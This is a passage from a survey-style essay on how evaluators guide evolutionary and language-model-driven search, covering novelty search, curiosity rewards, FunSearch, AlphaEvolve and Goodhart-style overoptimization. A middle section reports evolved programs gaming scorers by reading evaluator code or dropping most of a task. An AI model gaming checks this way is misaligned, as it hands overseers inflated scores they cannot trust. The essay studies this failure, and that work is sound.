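Even a critic with a full memory was easier for its own artist to satisfy than for artists from other runs. Evolution normally continued until an image's own critic rated it below 1 percent. Final critics from other runs of the same full-memory version gave these images an average rating of 62.4 percent. Some of that gap arises because the final critics had trained on more images, but it also suggests that many images passed by exploiting their own critic's particular weaknesses.

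## The case for rewarding novelty or curiosity instead of quality

All the evaluators described so far are meant to recognise good work, but searches have repeatedly found candidates that score highly and are not good. Some researchers have therefore stopped scoring quality. They reward a candidate for differing from earlier ones, or for teaching a learning system something, and expect valuable work to appear as a by-product. The failure to breed Picbreeder's skull image again supports this approach, because the pictures that led to the skull looked nothing like it.

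### Novelty search

The best-known method of this kind is novelty search, which ignores the goal and rewards behaviour that has not occurred before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, give the example of a two-legged robot learning to walk. Rewarding distance favours the robot that falls furthest forward, which is unlikely to lead to walking. Novelty search instead rewards each new way of falling, and once it has found the easy ones, a robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

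The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours μ:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of candidates that were highly novel when they appeared. Suppose the candidates are pictures, each placed by its brightness and symmetry on scales from 0 to 10. Let k be 2, and let the archive hold pictures at (0, 0), (0, 3) and (4, 0). A new picture at (4, 3) is 3 and 4 units from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 3.5. A picture at (0, 1) is 1 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours, so it scores 1.5. If the threshold for entering the archive is 2, only the first picture gets in. A second picture at (4, 3) would then have neighbours at distances 0 and 3 and score only 1.5, regardless of its quality.

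Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots that had a fixed time to get through a maze. Novelty search rewarded a robot for ending up where no robot had before. They compared it with the usual fitness function, which rewarded a robot for ending up near the goal, and with random selection. Each method had 40 runs per maze, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

| Robots selected for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
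|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Nearness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 | 4 |

The harder maze has dead ends close to the goal, so a robot must first move away from the goal to reach it. Selecting robots for nearness to the goal therefore did no better than selecting them at random. Even in the easier maze, novelty search needed about a third as many trials as selecting for nearness.

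Novelty search was helped, however, by walls that limited where a robot could go. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction. Selection for nearness to the goal succeeded in 2. Pictures are more like the open maze, since a program can draw endless different smudges.

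### Measuring difference

Novelty search rewards difference instead of quality, so someone still has to decide how to measure difference. Lehman and Stanley write that the measure "must be fitted to the domain". When they compared robots by their distance from the goal instead of their position, novelty search solved the harder maze in only 11 of 40 runs, because robots in opposite corners could count as identical. The measure can be crude, though. Dividing the maze into 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still worked.

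Counting the pixels that differ between pictures, the obvious way to measure their novelty, favours static. Two random black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels differ at about 5,000 of them, while two different line drawings on white paper may differ at only a few hundred. A search that used this measure could fill its archive with static, because each new random image would score as highly novel.

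Liapis, Martínez and colleagues (2021), in *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX*, learn the measure from the search's own output. Their system evolves CPPNs that draw spaceships for arcade games, in a repeating cycle:

1. Novelty search runs 100 times, and the ten most novel ships from each run form a set of 1,000.
2. An autoencoder trains on these ships. It receives each ship with some pixels erased and has to rebuild the original from only 64 numbers, so it has to pick up patterns that many ships share.
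3. Those 64 numbers become the embedding by which the next round of novelty search measures distance.

The researchers ran six rounds with retraining and six that kept the first embedding throughout. The first embedding was trained on simple V-shaped ships and mostly detected diagonal edges. Ships evolved with that embedding stayed simple even as their networks grew, while those evolved with retraining became curved and then spiky. Later embeddings also measured more variety among the ships from the fixed-embedding experiment, which suggests that the embeddings had become more general. In the last three rounds, however, the ships bred to differ on an embedding no longer scored as the most varied set on that embedding, perhaps because 64 numbers had become too few to describe them.

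The system calculates all these diversity scores from its own embeddings, and Liapis and colleagues acknowledge that the results are hard to evaluate because the system works independently of human taste. *Open-Ended Evolution for Minecraft Building Generation* (2022) extends the same cycle to buildings.

### What happens when the measure is retrained

Retraining changes every distance at once. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) addresses this in AURORA, which learns from raw sensor data how robot behaviours differ. After each retraining, AURORA recomputes the embedding of every item in the archive. It also regularly empties the archive and tries to put each item back, using a distance threshold that it adjusts to keep the archive near a chosen size. If the threshold is 2 and retraining moves two behaviours from 3 units apart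 to 1.5, AURORA may drop one of them, although neither behaviour has changed.

Frequent retraining was safer. When the researchers retrained rarely, the archive changed so much between updates that each one drastically rearranged the distances, and the archive covered fewer behaviours. The order of discovery also affected the arrangement. In a maze task with a two-number embedding, AURORA placed some robots far apart although they had finished side by side. A network trained from scratch on the same archive produced a more orderly arrangement.

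Using its learned measure, AURORA still covered nearly as wide a range of final positions as a search that measured final position directly. It also found ways for a six-legged robot to roll onto its back, which a measure based only on position cannot detect.

Cully and Demiris (2018), in *Hierarchical Behavioral Repertoires with Unsupervised Descriptors*, keep the distances from shifting by training the autoencoder in advance on a fixed set of handwritten digits. They then search for varied ways for a robot arm to draw digits, but the advance training limits the search to variety among shapes that resemble known digits.

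### Agents that prefer moderate novelty

Maximum novelty is an odd goal for art because people tend to enjoy work that is somewhat unfamiliar and reject work that is completely alien. Correia and colleagues count Rob Saunders's 2001 work among the early systems that gave novelty an important role. Saunders and John Gero built "curious agents", programs that evolve pictures and judge them by comparison with earlier ones. Each agent groups the pictures it has already processed around a small set of typical ones, and a new picture's novelty n is its distance from the closest typical one.

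The agent's interest rises with novelty and then falls again, a pattern that psychologists call the Wundt curve. Subtracting one S-shaped curve from another gives this shape:

$$\text{interest}(n) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(n-3)}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(n-7)}}$$

With these illustrative numbers, a completely familiar picture (n = 0) scores 0.002, a moderately novel one (n = 5) scores 0.96, and a very strange one (n = 10) also scores 0.002. The agents also sent each other pictures they found interesting. Agents whose preferred level of novelty was far from everyone else's got little recognition, and those with similar preferences formed cliques.

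This makes each agent's taste change with experience. But the designer still chooses how much unfamiliarity the agent prefers, and a picture can match that preference exactly and still be worthless.

### Rewarding progress

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the process of learning about a thing. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, argues that data seem beautiful to an observer who can compress them well, and interesting while the observer is getting better at compressing them. If C is the number of bits the observer needs to store an item D, then

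$$\text{interest} = C_{\text{before learning}}(D) - C_{\text{after learning}}(D)$$

A plain white square might take 20 bits both before and after the observer learns, so its interest is zero. Static might take 10,000 bits both times, so its interest is also zero. A spiral might take 3,000 bits at first and 1,800 once the observer has worked out the rule behind it, for an interest of 1,200. When there is nothing more to learn about the spiral, its interest falls to zero, although it remains beautiful. Schmidhuber wrote that "known beauty is boring" in an earlier paper, *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007).

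Liapis and colleagues see DeLeNoX as a version of this idea because its autoencoder keeps learning to compress new ships. They note that it differs in discarding its earlier ships after each round and in searching for the most different ship instead of the one that would improve the autoencoder most.

### The noisy TV problem

Schmidhuber's first version of curiosity rewarded an agent for prediction errors, so that it would seek out what it did not yet understand. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), this quickly caused problems in environments with randomness. Television static is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction errors can watch it forever and learn nothing.

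*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) describes an experiment in which researchers put a TV in a simulated maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, though in long runs the agents sometimes still learned to reach the maze's reward consistently. The researchers also point out that the distraction doesn't have to be random, because a pattern that an agent's model is too weak to learn is just as distracting.

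An agent can be heavily distracted with little damage to its final result. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent rewarded for novelty spent two to four times as long in the TV room as a goal-directed agent, yet the TV lowered their success rates by similar amounts, about 11 and 8 percent respectively. The novelty-seeking agent also visited 91 percent of the possible states, compared with 36 percent for the goal-directed agent. It would have scored much higher on a measure of diversity, but many of the states it visited existed only because of the TV.

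One version of AURORA favoured the behaviours that its autoencoder reconstructed worst, using reconstruction error as a measure of surprise. On the six-legged robot, this version's coverage eventually fell. Grillotti and Cully suspect that the archive filled with unusual behaviours, which then harmed the autoencoder's training.

Rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction error should keep it from fixating on static, because its error on static never shrinks. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) implements this reward with two networks. The first predicts what the agent will see next, and the second estimates how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is the logarithm of that earlier error minus the logarithm of the current one. For example, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39, if the error falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and zero if it stays at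 0.4.

In one test, the agents explored a simulated car's possible positions and speeds. In the noisy version, they could also take an action that replaced what they saw with random numbers. The table shows how much of this space four of the methods covered.

| Agent rewarded for | Coverage without noise (%) | Coverage with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5 | 67.0 |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2 | 61.0 |
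| Distance from earlier states | 82.2 | 53.5 |
| Prediction errors about things it can affect | 90.9 | 12.8 |

Rewarding progress lost the least performance under noise, but it did worse than the other three methods without noise. Its lead over the second method under noise is uncertain because each was run only five times and results varied widely between runs. Hou and colleagues describe exploration that reliably resists noise as an open problem.

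Learning progress is also a flawed reward for creative work because it depends on the learner. A fugue too complicated for the model to learn scores as badly as static. Many other things are learnable but trivial, so OMNI adds a language model to judge which learnable tasks are interesting.

### Removing the fitness function altogether

Novelty and progress are still scores, and Sharma (2026), in *Genesis*, tries to do without any, on the grounds that natural evolution has no fitness function. Digital organisms live under limits on energy and resources, and a genome four times as long needs eight times the basic upkeep. Among the organisms that meet the limits, one survives if no rival dominates it across energy efficiency, resource gathering and stability of interactions. A regulator tightens or loosens the limits to keep 70 to 90 percent of the population viable. Another component stores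 representative genomes, thins out dominant lineages, and reintroduces stored genomes when novelty falls too low.

Sharma counts a run as sustained if, typically, at least a tenth of genetic changes last more than 500 generations. Seven of 12 runs met this standard after external fitness was removed, a significantly better result than those of four comparison methods, including novelty search and MAP-Elites. With so few runs, the true success rate could be from about 30 to 80 percent. The organisms' complexity also levelled off in every successful run, so none met Sharma's stricter test for open-ended evolution, which requires complexity to keep rising.

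A second experiment tested whether organisms would become more complex if they could alter their surroundings. In ten runs they could use energy to release a lasting chemical, while in ten sham runs they used the same energy but released nothing. After 50,000 generations, the complexity of their actions was the same in both groups. The comparison was carefully controlled, but the measured complexity of the organisms' forms was zero in both groups, so it provides little evidence about what might raise the earlier ceiling. In a third experiment, Sharma protected new kinds of organism from competing with the whole population. The real and sham runs then began to differ, but this result comes from two short trial runs.

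Genesis removes the single score, but its designer still chose the three qualities on which organisms compete. It also relies on an archive that preserves novelty. Removing either the archive or the regulator raised the failure rate from 42 percent to over 90 percent. Sharma next plans to let whole worlds, each with its own physics, reproduce in proportion to the complexity they sustain, which amounts to a fitness function for worlds. None of the measurements show whether a person would find the organisms interesting.

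### Novelty with a minimum standard

Correia and colleagues object that novelty alone is "not a sufficient criterion for creativity". Each image of random static is new without being creative, and so is each wrong turn outside the maze. Their system therefore archives a new image only if it also passes as human art.

The standard can also be a written rule. DeLeNoX accepts a spaceship only if all its pixels connect and it fills at least half the sprite's width and height. Ships that pass compete on novelty alone. Ships that fail form a separate population and compete on how nearly they pass:

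$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{3}\left[\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{2w}{W}\right) + \max\left(0,\,1-\frac{2h}{H}\right) + \frac{A_s}{A}\right]$$

Here w and h are the ship's width and height, W and H are the sprite's, and A_s/A is the share of the ship's pixels in detached pieces. A ship that is tall enough but only a quarter of the sprite's width, with a tenth of its pixels detached, scores 1 − (0.5 + 0 + 0.1)/3 = 0.8. Any of its offspring that pass move to the other population, so a ship that narrowly fails can still be an ancestor of good ones.

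A minimum standard is easier to write or learn than a full measure of quality because it only has to separate acceptable work from unacceptable work. It also removes the incentive to keep raising the score, since candidates get no extra reward for exceeding the standard. But novelty search will still find the standard's mistakes because it spreads out over everything that passes. If a classifier accepts twenty kinds of worthless picture, the search rewards each kind as a discovery.

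## The case for keeping scores that a program can check

A mistake in a search's standard matters less if a program can apply the standard with certainty, as it can when checking whether a set of points contains three in a line. Supporters of this approach trust evolutionary search most on such problems. They want learned models to suggest candidates but not score them, because a bad score can misdirect the rest of the search, while a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to reject it.

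### FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. A language model writes programs, and an evaluator guards against the model's tendency to produce plausible but wrong answers.

The main example is the cap set problem, which concerns lists of n digits where each digit is 0, 1 or 2. Three different lists form a line if, in every position, their digits are either all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of lists that contains no line, and the problem is to find the largest one. For n = 2, the lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would create a line, consisting of 00, 01 and 02.

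FunSearch works as follows:

1. The user writes the evaluator and a skeleton program with one part left to evolve. For cap sets, the skeleton starts with an empty collection and keeps adding the list with the highest priority that doesn't complete a line. The part that evolves is the function that sets the priorities.
2. FunSearch picks two stored versions of this function, favouring high scorers, and shows them to the language model in order of score. The model writes a third version.
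3. The evaluator runs the new program. It discards programs that crash, take too long or give invalid output, and scores the rest by the size of the cap set they build.
4. The new program joins the archive, which consists of separate populations called islands. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a top program from a surviving island.

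For n = 8, the largest cap set anyone had found contained 496 lists. FunSearch found one with 512, although only 4 of 140 runs succeeded. Any two lists have exactly one third list that would complete a line with them, so to check the result, a program only has to look up that third list for each of the 130,816 pairs. The score is also exactly what mathematicians want to maximise, whereas scores for pictures or music rarely match the goal so closely.

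FunSearch works best when small improvements raise the score. In 2023, Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore considered proof search outside its scope, because it was unclear how to score a partial proof.

### AlphaEvolve and its successors

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) extended the method from single functions to whole files of code. It needs thousands of programs from the language model, where FunSearch needed millions, and can optimise several scores at once. Its archive combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites. The evolved program is often a method of searching for a solution rather than the solution itself. The evaluator runs it for a fixed time and scores the best solution it finds, so one call to the language model can lead to millions of trials that each take little compute.

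The usual method of multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and using it at two levels multiplies 4 × 4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. The evaluator rounds the numbers in each method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that is only approximately right cannot pass.

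Across more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on about 75 percent and beat it on about 20 percent. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues then tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). One problem was to find how small a set can be if it contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that the construction works, and a third wrote the proof in a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

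The method has since spread. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes it as a product for which users supply the evaluation metrics. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) uses an open-source version to study how many ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues let a language model run the search as well as write the programs, so it decides which earlier candidates to revisit and when to change direction. Their programs would have won seven past programming contests against human competitors. In October 2026, their system also held the best published bound for a problem in analysis, 1.50274. AlphaEvolve had lowered that bound from 1.5098 to 1.5053 the year before.

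The newest systems therefore use learned judgement more, but mostly before a candidate reaches the evaluator. AlphaEvolve allows one exception, in which users can have a language model grade a quality that is hard to express in code, such as simplicity. The grade can count as one of the scores or serve as a reason to discard a program.

### Programs that game written evaluators

Evaluators written as code can still be gamed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians published several papers on their findings, but gaming was a frequent problem. One reported that the system had invented a new type of list and redefined its length. Another said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, often "it was cheating". AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator,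 but the programs it evolves can exploit what the evaluator fails to check.

Some of the difficulty comes from the need for a gradual score. One mathematician wanted to slice every edge in a problem with as few flat cuts as possible. Counting the cuts gave the search too little guidance, because nearly all changes left the count the same. The AlphaEvolve team suggested allowing some missed edges but penalising them, which gives the search something to improve. The mathematician warned that slicing 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing them all, so the score that guides the search is still a proxy even though a program can check the target exactly.

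Farahbakhsh and colleagues found and fixed flaws in several evaluators that earlier work had used. Some didn't check that an answer was complete. Others ran a candidate's code in the same process that calculated its score, so the code could interfere with the calculation. One revealed test data that should have stayed hidden.

*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) reports that some programs gamed CloudCast, a task where the goal is to find a cheap way to send data between cloud computing services. These programs looked for the evaluator's code and used it to test many answers, instead of working out a plan from the information provided. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) describes programs that raised their score on a scheduling task by leaving out most of the work.

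| Task | Flaw in the evaluator | Best genuine score | Gamed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering a table's rows so that a language model can reuse earlier work | Accepted output that did not contain the original rows | 0.737 | 0.994 |
| Spreading a future workload evenly | Revealed the test workloads | 0.153 | 0.201 |
| CloudCast | Left its scoring code within a program's reach | About 0.01 | Typically above 0.015 |
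| Scheduling transactions | Accepted schedules with transactions missing | 4,386 | 21,277 |

The scheduling score is 1,000,000/(1 + t), where t is the total time the schedule takes, so a program could score higher by scheduling fewer transactions. The winning program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload, which cut t from 227 to 46 and made the score nearly five times higher. A jump that large is easy to notice, but an increase from 0.153 to 0.201 could be mistaken for ordinary progress.

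Sakarvadia and colleagues dealt with gaming on CloudCast by discarding every program that scored above 0.015. The score is 1/(1 + cost), so this cutoff corresponds to a cost of about $66. Their rule would have discarded a genuine program with a cost of $60 and kept a gamed one with a cost of $70.

These cases suggest that a written score isn't safe just because a program calculates it. They also show an advantage of written scores over learned evaluators, because a missing check is a specific error that someone can correct, whereas no single line of code makes a trained network overrate certain pictures. But finding the error still takes a person who knows what the program was supposed to do, and one of the mathematicians said that closing the loopholes took a lot of effort.

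Even an evaluator with no loopholes can measure the wrong thing. In one task that Farahbakhsh and colleagues examined, removing noise from a signal, the original clean signal is the perfect answer but scores 0.727, and an output that is too smooth can score higher. They kept the scoring formula so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones, and Oved and colleagues kept the flawed scheduling score for the same reason. A benchmark can therefore keep rewarding the wrong thing after researchers know about the flaw.

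### Whether the measured gains are real

Researchers usually compare these search methods by running each one only one to three times. Oved and colleagues ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 steps for each combination. On the CloudCast task, a method called EvoX had the lowest expected score from a single run but the highest from the best of 40. The best way to divide a fixed budget between more runs and longer runs also varied. On one task, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 steps, while OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22 steps. A reported win for one method may therefore hold only for the number of runs and steps tested.

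*Evolution or Illusion?* compares evolutionary methods with one another. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), by the same researchers, tests whether evolution is worth using at all by comparing it with asking the model for many separate programs and keeping the best. Tokens are the short pieces of text in which language-model use is measured. An evolutionary step used about 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes earlier programs, while a separate attempt used about 4,000 to 6,000. Comparisons that give both approaches the same number of programs therefore give evolution about six times as much computing.

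With equal tokens and gamed programs removed, evolution's advantage over separate attempts was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In one of those 12, separate attempts scored slightly higher. On the scheduling task, the best evolutionary method scored five times as high as separate attempts before the correction and 2 percent higher after it. Evolution kept an advantage of 23 to 28 percent in the other three combinations, all on the Heilbronn triangle problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues think repeated editing continues to help on this problem, whereas on the others a fresh attempt is almost as good.

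The comparison may understate what evolutionary search can do, because it ended while the evolutionary runs were still improving and the separate attempts had nearly levelled off. Sakarvadia and colleagues combined the two methods, spending part of a fixed budget on separate attempts and then starting the evolutionary search from the best of them. This improved three established systems by 2 to 21 percent.

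Both approaches depend on an evaluator to pick the best programs, so these results give reason to doubt how much evolution adds on some tasks, but not to replace checkable scores with learned ones.

### What a program cannot check

A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true but not that it is worth proving. Lean would accept a correct proof that 1,000,001 + 1 = 1,000,002 just as it accepted the result about lines in every direction. People chose the 67 problems that Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve and decided which answers were interesting enough to study further. One mathematician in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues could not tell whether a high-scoring result was a lucky arrangement or an interesting new strategy.

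A program can count a story's words or a haiku's syllables, but it cannot check whether a story is good, and it would accept a haiku of nonsense words. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* allows an expert to certify that a result is correct when a computer cannot confirm it. For a story, that expert would be a reader, which brings back the slow human judgement that researchers have been trying to avoid since the 1990s.

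### Turning taste into a checklist

One possible compromise is to break a general judgement into a list of narrower ones. Spector and Alpern's jazz rules were an early attempt. A program could check every rule, but the music was still disappointing.

Language models make it possible to include criteria that a program cannot check. Suppose criterion i is worth $w_i$ points, and $c_i$ is 1 if a story meets it and 0 if not. The score is then

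$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

A checklist for a spy story might give 1 point for staying under 1,000 words, 1 for naming both main characters, 3 for an ending that follows from earlier events, and 5 for making the reader care what happens. A program can check the first two criteria, worth 2 of the 10 points, but a person or a language model has to judge the other two. Most of the score is therefore a matter of opinion, even though a program can add up the points without error.

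The novelty check that Sakarvadia and colleagues borrowed from another search system gives a language model a list of which differences between two programs matter, such as a different algorithm, and which to ignore, such as renamed variables. The model then judges whether a new program is different enough to keep. The check did not consistently improve the best scores. This is only indirect evidence about taste, since the tasks had numerical goals and the list concerned novelty.

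Narrow questions may be easier to answer than "Is this story good?", and they make it easier to see where two readers disagree. But each answer can be wrong. If a model judges each of ten criteria correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right for only 35 percent of stories. A search will favour the stories that the model mistakenly scores too high. People also have to choose and weight the criteria, and a story that meets them all can still be dull.

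## Does an accurate evaluator stay accurate on what the search finds?

Nobody can find a missing check by reading through a trained evaluator, so its makers usually report its accuracy on examples held out of training. But a search does not draw its candidates from those examples. GP-Music's neural critic and Machado and colleagues' classifier both did well on held-out examples but misjudged what the search produced. Ordinary probability would cause some of this misjudgment in any imperfect evaluator.

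### How much of a winning score is error

Suppose each candidate has a true value v, which is how much people would like it, and the evaluator adds an error e, so that the score is u = v + e. Let v and e be independent and normally distributed (bell-shaped) with averages of zero and variances σ_v² and σ_e². The expected true value of a candidate with score u is then

$$\mathrm{E}[v \mid u] = u \cdot \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

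The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in value. If both variances are 1, it equals one half, so candidates that score 3 have an average true value of 1.5.

Suppose the search picks the highest scorer out of 1,000 candidates. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The top score is therefore about 4.6 on average, of which about 2.3 is true value and 2.3 is error. Picking by true value instead would give a candidate with a true value of 3.24 on average. Yet the evaluator does reasonably well on the usual test, ranking a random pair of candidates correctly 75 percent of the time.

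The evaluator's errors average zero over all 1,000 candidates but not for the winner, because selection favours candidates the evaluator overrates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

Searching harder still finds better candidates under these assumptions. With a million candidates, the top candidate has a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. Its score is more inflated than before, but its true value is also higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the same formula and point out that it cannot explain a true value that falls while the score rises. When that happens, at least one assumption must be wrong.

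### Errors with heavy tails

The errors may not be normally distributed. They could instead have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Enormous errors would then be rare, but more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the true values are still normal with variance 1, but the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x³ for any x above 1. The chance of an error above 20 is then 1 in 8,000, while the chance of a true value above 10 is about 1 in 10²³. Nearly every candidate that scores 20 is therefore an ordinary one with a huge error, and its expected true value is close to zero. If the errors were normal with variance 1, a score of 20 would most likely come from about 10 points of value and 10 of error.

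*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. If errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the candidates above it back to the population average, because selection ends up finding only large errors. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead rises without limit.

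For pictures or stories, it may be more realistic to assume that true value has a maximum. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) analyze this case for a search that generates N candidates and keeps the highest scorer. If the evaluator's errors are normally distributed, the winner's true value approaches the maximum as N grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink exponentially, it levels off above average. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the average.

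True value can be slow to come back down. In simulations with up to 512 candidates, it clearly peaked and then declined when errors were strongly heavy-tailed. With the mildest heavy tails tested, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although in theory it must eventually come back down.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They find that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal.

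It is unclear whether real evaluators have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues scored tens of thousands of text sequences with two openly available preference models. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They also searched for text that would score extremely high and found only modest gains, on sequences that a language model would almost never write. They note that a stronger search might have found larger gains.

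### Errors that depend on quality

The other doubtful assumption is that an evaluator's errors are independent of the quality of the work. An evaluator trained mostly on competent work may score competent work consistently and incompetent work erratically. Errors like these can ruin a search even if they are normally distributed.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse this for answers that are either correct or wrong. Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers μ_w and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones are more spread out, selection helps at first and then does harm. The best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at roughly

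$$n^\star = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

candidates. Suppose we apply this to stories that are simply good or bad. Good stories score 1 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad ones score 0 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The crossover comes at about 260 stories. If the bad stories' standard deviation were 1.1, it would come at about 5 × 10²¹, and nobody would ever reach it.

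These two evaluators would perform almost identically in an ordinary accuracy test. Shown one good and one bad story, the one that fails at 260 would prefer the good story 73 percent of the time, and the other 75 percent. This accuracy determines whether using the evaluator to choose between two candidates beats taking one at random, but the result of choosing among thousands depends on the spread of the scores.

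Gui and colleagues simulated evaluator errors that were normally distributed but largest for the worst candidates. In the worst case, picking the top-scoring candidate ended up worse than picking one at random. One evaluator had a rank accuracy of 0.83 even though its selections got worse as the number of candidates grew.

The error can also depend on true value in other ways. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the evaluator scores very good and very bad candidates exactly but mediocre ones with a lot of noise. The highest scores then go to overrated mediocre candidates, so the winner's true value never exceeds the top of the mediocre range. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which large errors tend to accompany low true values, so the winners' true value falls towards zero as their scores rise. The heaviness of an evaluator's error tail is therefore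 not enough to determine whether it is safe to search against.

### Making candidates instead of choosing them

Everything so far assumes a fixed pool. Evolution builds each generation from the winners of the last, so it can also accumulate their errors.

In the equal-variance example, evolution would pick the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates, make 1,000 mutated copies of it and repeat. If each copy inherits its parent's true value and the evaluator's error about its parent, and mutation adds a separate random amount with variance 1 to both the value and the error, then the winner after ten rounds of selection scores about 46, with 23 points of value and 23 of error. A fixed pool of any realistic size would almost never contain a score of 46.

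Even that is optimistic, because it assumes the evaluator is as reliable at a score of 46 as at a score of 2. Its training examples probably contained nothing above about 5. Beyond that the evaluator has to extrapolate, and selecting for high scores pushes the search strongly toward any direction in which the evaluator extrapolates badly.

Gao and colleagues describe a similar difference between two ways of improving a language model's answers. Best-of-n generates n answers from the same model and keeps the highest scorer, so its answers stay close to what the model would normally write. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model repeatedly, with each adjustment building on the last. In the most extreme failure, the trained model could get an enormous average score by occasionally producing a wildly overrated output while otherwise changing very little. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds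 for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids this failure for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, because the top score among n answers grows slowly with n.

### Fooling images

In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of how evolution can fool an accurate classifier. They had hoped to evolve recognisable pictures, but many of the results were what they called "fooling images", which a network classified with near certainty and people could not recognise at all. Their Innovation Engine work grew out of the same experiments.

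"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested a network that misread only 0.94 percent of test images of handwritten digits. Evolution produced new images for it using two encodings. The direct encoding changed each pixel separately and produced static, while the other used a CPPN to draw the image and produced regular patterns. With either encoding, evolution needed only a few dozen generations to find unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. By generation 200, the median confidence had reached 99.99 percent.

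The researchers suspected that the digit network was easy to fool because it had trained on only 60,000 images, so they repeated the experiment with a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs. Static was much less successful than CPPN images at fooling this network, but the network still assigned static images to 45 of the 1,000 categories with at least 99 percent confidence.

The CPPN images often contained a few distinctive details of the category, such as red stitching on white for "baseball" and a grid of buttons for "remote control". Many images repeated one detail, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. A person would find fifty rows of buttons less like a remote control, but the network responded mainly to the presence of buttons.

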